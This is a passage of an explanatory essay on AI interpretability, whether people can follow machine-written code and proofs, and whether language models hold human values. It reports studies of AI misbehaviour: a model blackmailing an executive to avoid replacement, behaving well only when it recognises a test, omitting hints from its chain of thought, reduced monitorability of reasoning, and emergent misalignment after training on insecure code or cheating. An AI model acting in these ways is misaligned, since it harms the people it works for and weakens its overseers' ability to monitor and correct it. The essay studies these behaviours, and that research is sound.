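Processing outside the workspace still handles many tasks. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the strongest contents of the workspace reduced the model's accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but it could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions. Its performance on arithmetic problems fell less if it wrote out its steps.

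This resembles Vinge's milder picture of superhumanity, in which the creature is like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. In these models, though, many of the features outside the workspace seem to handle routine work such as grammar and bookkeeping.

Reading the workspace can also show why a model behaves well. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could avoid being replaced by blackmailing an executive. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its workspace, and it attempted no blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, so its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test.

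The method is poorly suited to finding alien concepts because it describes everything in words that people already use. The phrase "prompt injection", the name for a kind of attack on AI systems, appears only as two separate words, and a concept with no human name might appear as scattered words or not at all. The researchers found some lists they couldn't make sense of. They don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name, or real content they failed to recognise, and they haven't measured how common such lists are. Researchers would learn more about alien concepts from that figure than from any of the successful swaps.

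Anthropic was studying its own models and invited outside experts to comment in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, had helped develop the theory about the brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they discussed the work with one of its researchers over several rounds, and that the paper changed partly in response to their questions. This scrutiny is useful, but it isn't an independent replication of the experiments.

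### Do different learners find the same concepts?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If learning about the world leads every capable learner towards the same concepts, concepts alien to humans should be rare.

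To test this, researchers can give photographs to a vision network and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, they find the ten others that the vision network represents most similarly. They do the same with the captions and count how many of the ten match. With 1,024 photographs, about 1 per cent would match by chance. Global measures instead compare the overall arrangement of all the photographs with that of all the captions. On both kinds of measure, more capable language models had seemed more like vision networks.

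*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that part of this came from the networks' size. Networks with more neurons per layer can look alike on global measures by chance. Networks with more layers offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report only the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the photographs, measured the similarity again, and counted only similarity above this baseline.

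Gröger and colleagues did this for 204 pairs of networks. On one global measure, the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by matching neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. The networks increasingly matched in which items they placed close together, but not in how close they placed them. Two maps might likewise both show Bath next to Bristol but differ in the distance between the cities and the shape of the country. The researchers named their weaker version of the hypothesis after Aristotle.

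Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers, so they consider it an open question whether the global version is true.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights and finds that they are much more alike in how they process their input than in how they get from there to an answer. Untrained networks also scored higher for similarity than trained ones, at 0.864 against 0.612, so at least some of the similarity comes from the networks' shared design rather than from training. But these scores come from one of the global measures that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable, so the exact numbers may be inaccurate.

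Others object that the hypothesis is too vague to test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that researchers must specify what to compare and what counts as the same before anyone can assess it. If the comparison is flexible enough, almost any two networks will match. Sutter and colleagues found this problem with elaborate translations. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", including for the human brain, but accepts that there is no consensus on what the representations converge to.

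The comparison with brains matters most for human understanding. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to predict that larger and better models should match recordings of brain activity more closely. The reasoning is that greater size and competence push models towards a true picture of the world, and that brains contain such a picture too. This is a sensible test, but it faces the same measurement difficulties, as Gröger and colleagues note that the choice of measure can completely change which models look most like the brain.

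The agreement about neighbours has held up best of these results. It is encouraging but limited, because it concerns photographs and captions, which people already know how to describe. A machine that places otters near beavers may have what it needs to form our concepts, but we may lack what we need to form its concepts, as in the example of the gloves and their batches of dye. Machines could also converge with one another on concepts that no person has.

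### Whether more capable models are easier to read

There is some evidence that networks become easier to describe as they become more capable. The clock network became simpler as it improved, because a general rule needs less machinery than thousands of memorised answers. Sutter and colleagues found that training simplified the translation between a network and an algorithm. In the experiments with hidden middle steps, swaps succeeded 54 per cent of the time in Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Larger models were also better at keeping a requested concept in the workspace while copying an unrelated sentence.

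This is a small sample from one company, and the two larger models did equally well on the swaps. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know how the workspace changes with a model's size.

Other evidence suggests that networks become harder to describe as they grow more capable. Nanda and colleagues warned that their own methods would not easily scale, pointing out that larger models use more and larger circuits to do more difficult things. The GPT-4 result also suggests that extracted features don't capture some of the abilities a model gains from additional training. Hewitt and colleagues expect machines' concepts to diverge from ours once machines surpass people.

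Both trends could be real. A more capable model might have a workspace that is easier to read, while a complete account of its circuits becomes longer and less practical. People would then understand the workspace better and the rest of the model less completely. To find out, researchers could apply the same method to a series of increasingly capable models and ask people to predict the effects of interventions in each. No such comparison seems to exist yet.

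Practice might also move a skill to where researchers can't read it. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in its workspace. When the researchers asked how long a line was, the number appeared there and the model could report it. The model evidently tracked the length all along in a form that the method couldn't read, much as a typist may need to look down to say where a letter is on the keyboard. Gurnee and colleagues warn that harmful behaviour could become just as automatic if training reinforced it enough. They studied mainly finished models, so their experiments can't show whether skills leave the workspace as a model masters them.

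## Whether people can follow the reasoning, code and proofs machines now produce

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the total while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding the units and carrying the one, as taught in school. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing about addition, and its actual method from practice at getting sums right.

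### Steps on the page

Current models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work before it produces each word. To multiply 47 by 86 without writing any steps, it would have to fit the whole calculation into those layers. If it first writes that 47 times 80 is 3,760 and 47 times 6 is 282, it can read those numbers back and only has to add them to get 4,042.

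The steps a model writes before answering should be better evidence of its reasoning than an explanation written afterwards, because the model uses them to reach the answer. But companies train models to reason this way mainly by rewarding correct final answers. This encourages useful steps, whether or not a person can read them, and doesn't penalise a model for relying on something it never writes down.

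Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for such omissions in 2025. They asked models the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model chose A only with the hint, the hint had probably caused the choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of such cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, a reader would have seen an argument for A that didn't mention the hint.

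Readability is a separate problem. Arun Jose compared 14 reasoning models in 2025 and found that most of them, though not Claude, sometimes wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave a clear final answer. They did this more often on harder questions. When he made one model answer using only the readable parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent, so the unreadable parts seemed to help. Yet when he ran the same questions repeatedly, the less readable attempts were as accurate as the others, which makes it hard to say how those parts helped.

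Researchers at OpenAI reported in late 2025 that training two of its models had not made their reasoning much less informative on average, although it became shorter and less revealing on some questions that needed little reasoning. In 2026, the model card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. Monitorability is how well an observer, usually another AI model, can tell from a model's written reasoning what the model is doing. Astra scored lower than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, so shorter output does not fully explain the decrease.

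OpenAI says it has seen no evidence that Astra hides its reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. Astra's written reasoning apparently still means what it seems to mean, but it leaves out more. This may be because Astra uses a looped transformer, which sends its activations through the same layers several times and can therefore do more computation before it writes anything. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies extending the technique until people could not follow models' reasoning at all.

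None of this shows whether the missing steps were too difficult for people to follow. The models left out the hint about the professor even though it was very easy to understand.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs, tests and packages software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. Jarred Sumner began it in 2021 by translating part of another program, line for line, from the language Go into Zig. In 2026 he moved Bun from Zig to Rust, using Claude to do the translation. The translation covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with one engineer in charge. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the story.

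A person reading 400 lines an hour, which is fast for careful reading, would get through about a fifth of the old version in 11 days of working day and night. So the engineer must have relied on something other than reading. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that 64 copies of Claude worked in four groups for about two days, and each change went through two adversarial machine reviews before it went in. None of the code compiled at the end of those two days. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors reported by Rust's compiler.

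The compiler rejects many programs that might use a piece of memory after releasing it, unless the programmer has marked the code as an exception. Sumner had been worrying about crashes in Bun, which was prone to them because it mixed two ways of managing memory. The compiler can rule out many such memory mistakes in every unmarked line, including lines that nobody reads.

A team can also check a port unusually thoroughly, because the old version shows what the new one should do in any situation and the same tests can be run on both. The interface can stay fixed too, because Bun's users need their own programs to keep working. The new version soon went into service. The developer Simon Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude's coding program on his computer, found the names of 563 Rust files from Bun, and concluded that the new version was running on millions of devices.

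People seem to have relied on tests and interfaces instead of reading most of those lines. The people in charge still understood the program at the level of its main parts. The file names Willison found include a bundler and a development server, which any Bun engineer would recognise, so someone investigating a fault would at least know where to start. But this depends on the old program, which people had designed. A translation can also preserve a forgotten assumption, as the software on Ariane 5 did. If Claude had designed a new program of the same size, people would have had no earlier version to compare it with and might not have recognised how its parts were organised.

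### Approved, but perhaps not read

Most programmers still work in teams whose members are supposed to review each other's pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but the gap vanished when the figures were weighted by contributor. Among the heaviest users of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent.

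That last group matters most here because its way of working will spread if companies hand more of their programming to machines. Review rates also tend to overstate how well people understand the code, because they count approvals given after a glance. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI in open-source projects closed without explicit review. Oddly, changes from developers with little responsibility for the program got through faster and with less scrutiny than changes from its core members.

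People seem to find machine-written code harder to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people.

Reviewers who read less might miss more faults. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) looked for this among 802 developers at a company whose "2x mandate" pressed them to double their output, and found no clear evidence of it. If more defects were getting through, developers should have had to fix AI-written changes more often. A bug fix by the same developer did follow within a week 5.3 percentage points more often than after other changes, but a new feature also followed 4.8 points more often, because these developers were submitting more of everything. After the study adjusted for this, the difference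 was 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

They call this result suggestive because they couldn't match each fix to the specific files it repaired. The study also can't detect a fault that shows up a year later, or one that someone else fixes. Still, it gives no sign that code soon breaks when people review it less carefully. A company might keep its software working for quite some time while fewer and fewer of its staff could explain it.

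### Seven hundred papers at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely the work of an unreleased model, on 372 open problems in mathematics. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed some result on roughly one in eleven. It claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. About 42 per cent came with a complete proof in Lean, a proof assistant like the one that settled doubts about the four-colour theorem.

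Errors turned up within a day. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction in two others, and that OpenAI withdrew all three and revised 14 more. Leech and colleagues consider this number of repairs normal for frontier mathematics, and three withdrawals out of 722 is few, but the count includes only errors that someone had found. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs not checked in Lean to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

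Opinions of the writing varied more. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the manuscripts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other mathematicians better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He couldn't make sense of the paper and told her that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin".

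Lee also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the most prominent results, and it called the paper "a serious hallucination". The reply suggests that people can't always rely on a publicly available model to explain what a stronger one has written, though it doesn't show that the result was wrong.

### What a Lean check certifies

A Lean proof is a computer program in which every step must follow from the axioms of mathematics or from something already proved. A small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel has no bugs and accepts the whole proof, the final statement follows from the axioms.

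The final statement may still differ from the one people care about. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the programmer declared the numbers to be natural numbers, which have no negatives. Someone who copies a formula from a textbook without noticing this may prove a different theorem, perhaps a trivial one. A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, though not the proof. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

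The kernel can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug, now fixed, that let Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. The usual protection is to run the proof through several checkers written by different people in different programming languages, which are unlikely to share a bug.

Even when a computer checks a proof flawlessly, the argument it checked may differ from the one people are reading. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the two didn't correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean proof solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two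 distinct proofs. Mathematicians who were struggling through the paper because they thought a computer had checked its argument were therefore studying one it hadn't checked.

As with the four-colour theorem, a check doesn't explain why a theorem is true. Dozens of Claude agents wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to produce such a proof with other people, compiled the code himself and said we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Specialists have understood a proof of the theorem since the 1990s, so the check added only certainty.

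But formal proof can also help people understand. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked for help with one of his proofs, which he didn't fully trust. Johan Commelin led a team that verified it in Lean by July 2022. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), they verified and simplified it "without fully understanding the proof", and Scholze described Lean as an assistant for getting through a "thick jungle". The team learned from writing the code themselves over about a year and a half and having to decide at each stage what the next lemma should be, an education nobody gets when a machine produces the code in 11 days.

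### A proof with no paper

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This conjecture from 1859 limits how much the number of primes below a given number can differ from its predicted value. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their subject. Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code but no conventional paper.

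By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the proof. Volunteers had used two separate tools to confirm that the proof established the standard statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted long before, and several independent checkers had accepted every step. The announcement ended by looking forward to work that would "help explain the new ideas". Mathematicians became almost certain of the result before any of them could explain how the proof worked.

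IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that even the proof's author, Alpöge, claimed only limited mastery of some of the mathematics involved and admitted that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His attempt at a readable version grew to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects reactions to the proof. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all. Brian Conrad of Stanford thought it outrageous to release a proof without fully understanding it.

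A committee of five physicists had reached a similar position ten days earlier. OpenAI had asked them to assess a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they checked that the Lean version, about a million lines long, corresponded to the problem, and said they were satisfied. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. Unlike the specialists who classified the finite simple groups, they had no human author to question about the parts they couldn't follow.

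### Too long, badly explained or out of reach

People may fail to follow a machine's work because they don't have time to read it, because it is badly explained, or because its ideas are beyond them. Only the last would be evidence for Vinge's opaque wall, and either of the other two is easy to mistake for it.

There is plenty of evidence that people lack time. Alpöge's 17 million lines of code would take 21 years to read at 400 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year. But Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that by 25 November Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, had rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, which would take less than five weeks to read at that rate. Six different checkers accepted this version. Sernau's group also made an edition of about 300,000 lines, which they call the readable one, presumably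 because they left in what a reader needs. Most of the original 17 million lines evidently had nothing to do with how deep the proof is. Similarly, Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, reports that his own 145-page paper, which he had no trouble understanding, turned into 270,000 lines of Lean in about 36 hours.

Bad explanations seem just as common, and people can often fix them. OpenAI's staff edited one of the October papers for readability. It proves that a strip of the complex plane contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function, and Leech and colleagues could describe its main contribution in a sentence, as a way to make two existing methods of comparison compatible. For an earlier set of ten results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people helped prepare the manuscripts. Such help doesn't scale well to 722 papers,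 and labs have had less reason to provide it since people began using Lean to establish whether a result is right. Labs also neglect the clarity of models' written reasoning during training.

It is much harder to find evidence that people cannot understand the ideas. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, discusses a machine's proof of a theorem he had left open in 2016 and always meant to return to. He found the accompanying summary of the model's reasoning opaque, but he could see that the proof starts where his own paper stopped and overcomes that paper's limitations with tricks that specialists in neighbouring fields probably know. The Yang–Mills proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans" people would have completed the work by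 the 1990s.

Rubinstein has been writing a guide to the Riemann proof with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove. That is a large gap, but he was able to state all 13 in the classical terms of number theory. Mathematicians are also still checking a rival 900-page proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If his proof is correct, people can reach the theorem by themselves, although perhaps by an easier route than Claude's.

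These cases are favourable because Yuen and Witten were commenting on work close to what they already knew, and no one can report the contents of papers that nobody can read. Mathematics is also a poor place to look for alien concepts. Lean accepts a new concept only if someone defines it in terms of concepts it already has, so every idea in a checked proof has at least one translation into human mathematics. But if the definition runs to thousands of clauses, a mathematician may read the translation and still not understand the idea.

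So far the observations support the limits of time and explanation, and they leave open the third possibility, that some ideas are beyond human reach. We could learn more from the Riemann proof. Fields medalist Terence Tao expects it to take time to digest and notes that there is at least a human author to consult. If number theorists can teach its main ideas to graduate students in a few years, the 17 million lines were hard to follow mostly because they were badly written. It would be much better evidence of ideas beyond human reach than anything the machines have produced if number theorists still couldn't say why the argument works after studying a short version with good definitions for years.

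## Whether artificial minds take on human social traits and values

People mostly predict one another from desires, beliefs and social norms, without knowing how the other person's brain works. If a friend wants to catch the six o'clock train and believes the station is ten minutes away, he will probably leave home by ten to six, and if there is a queue for tickets he will join the end of it. In the same way, someone can work for years beside a colleague whose proofs she can't follow, as long as she has a fair idea of what he wants.

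If the same method worked on a mind far more capable than ours, people could predict much of its behaviour without following its thinking. But the method works only on things whose behaviour fits a pattern of beliefs, desires and norms, and a machine's might not.

### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett called this method the intentional stance. You treat the machine as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever would best serve those wants if those beliefs were true. Dennett contrasted this with predicting a thing's behavior from the laws of physics or from its design. One of his examples was a chess computer. Deep Blue's opponents could be fairly sure that it would take a queen they had left undefended for no reason.

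People can describe a computer as having beliefs and desires without believing that it is conscious. Dennett held that if this kind of description predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the system really does have beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. Critics find this standard too generous, since a thermostat nearly meets it. Still, it suggests a practical way to judge how far a machine holds a value, by testing how well the same preference predicts what it does in many different situations.

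A machine could pass this test and still be very unlike us. If it always wanted a prime number of sheep, people could learn to predict it, but they would have to discover each of its wants separately, whereas they can guess most of a human stranger's wants from their own.

Social behavior in a machine is often weak evidence that it holds values, and evidence that it holds values is often weak evidence that its successors will keep them.

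### Why a model might resemble us

Unlike AlphaZero, language models first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. A model can better continue a letter that begins "This is the third time your dog has" if it represents what annoyed neighbours want and how rude they usually are. A model trained on millions of letters, novels and court reports should therefore learn a good deal about human motives.

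Training on human writing lets a language model imitate almost anyone, including unpleasant people. Companies then train it further to behave as one character, usually a helpful and polite assistant, by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. Human traits can therefore come from both the writing and the choice of character.

Neither guarantees that the traits go deep, just as an actor can play a generous man every night and be mean at home. Training also increasingly rewards models for solving problems rather than for sounding like people, and *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) reports that this makes their language drift on unfamiliar problems.

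### Twenty-four agents choose a letter

Conventions are among the simplest social traits. A bow works as well as a handshake for greeting people, provided everyone agrees on which to use. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether copies of a language model would arrive at a convention without anyone organising it.

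In the standard version, 24 copies of a model played a game in randomly chosen pairs. Each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both players gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy had a record of its own last five games but was not told it belonged to a group. The players rarely matched early on, but soon every copy chose the same letter every time. This happened with all four models tested, within about 15 rounds for three of them. It also happened in populations of 200.

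Agreement alone is weak evidence that the models are like people. The researchers compared their results with a simple mathematical model of the game, in which each agent remembers names and keeps the one that last worked. This model reproduced the course of events well, even though an agent needs no social instincts to follow such a rule.

The models' biases are more informative. In one version with two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 showed no clear preference on its first move, choosing M 50.8 per cent of the time in 10,000 trials. But after playing M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, it chose M 85 per cent of the time. When the letters in that history were swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like this pushed whole populations towards M, which someone who had tested a single copy on its first move would not have predicted.

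The researchers then added agents that always used the rival letter, to see how many it took to overturn a settled convention. In similar experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent of the group. Among the models it ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter with no dissenters. The models give way to committed minorities, as people do, but the minority needed is often much smaller or larger than it would be among people.

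Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may have read about such games and be repeating the known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), the researchers answered that every model they asked thought it was playing against one partner. A model acting on that belief would stick to the first letter that worked, and if every pair did so, the population would never agree. A memorised script also would not explain why minorities overturn a convention. This is a good answer about how the group reaches agreement, but the game involved only meaningless letters, and the researchers say future work should study norms on matters such as gender and race.

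### Fair offers and familiar games

The problem of memorised results is worse in games that people have studied for decades. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse a small share because they think it unfair, even though accepting would leave them better off. When Flint Ashery and colleagues informally tried the game on language models in early 2024, most of the models cited the published research as the basis for their choices. A fair offer from such a model may show only that its training data included this research.

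In 2024, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared GPT-4 with tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries, using games that measure fairness, trust, cooperation and attitudes to risk. They reported that its behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of a randomly chosen person. Where it differed from average human behaviour, it tended to be more generous and cooperative.

This is a fairly easy test to pass, because people vary so much. A model that always offered half the money would behave like many individual people, but a thousand copies of it wouldn't vary as a thousand people do. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites research showing that models' answers are much more alike than people's. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither does. Flint Ashery and colleagues point to experiments with this game in which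 models behaved neither like typical people nor like perfectly rational players.

Models resemble some people more than others. In 2023, Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues gave GPT models questions from an international survey of values. The models' answers were closest to those of people in rich Western societies. The more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less the models' answers resembled those of its people, with a correlation of about −0.7. Someone in rural Pakistan may therefore have to learn to understand reactions that someone in Boston would find natural.

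### What models say they prefer

To find out whether models hold values in Dennett's sense, researchers have to look for preferences that are consistent with one another. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 language models to say which of two outcomes they preferred, swapping the order in case a model favoured whichever came first.

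The researchers then tried to explain all of a model's choices with a single scale. Each outcome x has an average value μ<sub>x</sub> on the scale and a variance σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup>, which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that the model prefers x to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>y</sub><sup>2</sup>)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average of 1.0, y has an average of 0.4 and both variances are 0.18, the fraction equals 1, so the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The scale is a good summary if it also predicts choices that the researchers left out when they fitted it.

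It predicted a model's preferences better the more capable the model was. Circular preferences, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a holiday and a holiday to a parrot, also became rarer. Random answers would produce a circle in a quarter of such triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1 per cent. More capable models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues suggest may be due to overlap in the models' training data.

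Some of these preferences look human. When offered $1,000 now or a larger sum in up to five years, GPT-4o discounted the future the way people tend to, steeply at first and then more gently. Others are hard to recognise as human. The researchers calculated that GPT-4o would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, though it might deny this if asked directly.

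The researchers calculated the figure of ten lives from a fitted curve rather than asking the model for it. The curve gives the value of saving N lives as a ln N + b, with separate constants for each country. If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. Halving a, which measures how strongly the number of lives affects the value, would raise the exchange rate from ten to 100 even if the difference in b stayed the same. The large ratio may therefore owe as much to indifference about numbers, which is common in people too, as to a strong preference for one nationality.

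### What models do

A model that gives coherent answers about its preferences may not act on them. Mazeika and colleagues checked this by asking open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the one they had ranked highest more than 60 per cent of the time. That is encouraging, but the test still measured only what the models said they would do.

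*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models and four subjects, including animals and government policy. The fitted scales predicted an average of 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fitting, so the newer models' preferences were coherent too. But the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. Similarly, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from a model's choices under uncertainty described its later actions substantially better than the preferences it stated.

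Even stated preferences can be inconsistent when the questions ask for amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge what a described person would pay for various things. If a model says the person would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, it should also say she would pay £10 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The models' answers were too inconsistent for any single scale to reproduce them. However, these were judgements about someone else's wants, and a model could be inconsistent about those while being consistent about its own.

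*Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the economists' distinction between stated and revealed preferences to models, and notes that people also say one thing and do another. We can allow for this in people because we know roughly how they fall short of what they say. They exercise less and give less to charity than they intend to, for instance. We have had little practice doing this with models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, refrained from blackmail partly because it recognised the situation as a test, a reason a person would rarely have.

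So today's models partly pass the test of holding values. Their preferences form a stable pattern when researchers ask about them in a certain way, and that pattern somewhat influences what the models do, but much less than someone relying on it would want.

### A lesson in bad code

Further training can also change a model's character much more than its trainers intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result the researchers called emergent misalignment. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the rate of harmful answers as about 20 per cent for GPT-4o and 50 per cent for the later GPT-4.1.

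Another model, trained on flawed code that the user had requested for a computer security class, did not show the broad change. The code was just as bad, but providing it was not dishonest. So the model that did change seems to have learned less about code than about the sort of character who supplies it. People make similar inferences, and would probably not trust a plumber with their savings if he had secretly left a leak behind their wall.

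Other narrow lessons have also made models broadly misaligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) lists earlier experiments with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, and proposes that training a model against its own beliefs can be a cause. Learning to cheat on training tasks has had the same effect. Different lessons shift a model's activations in nearly the same direction, possibly because it is easier to train a model to be bad in general than to be bad at one thing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that adding that direction in a model with 14 billion weights produced misaligned answers up to half the time, and that removing it from a misaligned model eliminated them.

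*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that, after narrow training, some questions brought out far worse answers than others, and that a model's activations before the training helped to predict which questions these would be. People might therefore be able to anticipate some of the damage by examining a model before training it.

Repairing it is harder. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent after training on risky financial advice. Pushing its activations towards honesty lowered the rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent, depending on the method. The model's score on a test of honesty rose above its original level, so the treatment fully restored honesty but only partly restored other virtues.

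Some repairs only hide the problem. *Knowingly Wrong* cites work by Dubiński and colleagues, who tried mixing harmless examples into the training, adding harmless training afterwards, and using prompts during training that were meant to stop the bad behaviour from spreading. The models then did well on general tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training. Someone who knew such a model only through ordinary conversation would have a false picture of its character and no reason to doubt it.

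### Owls after ten generations

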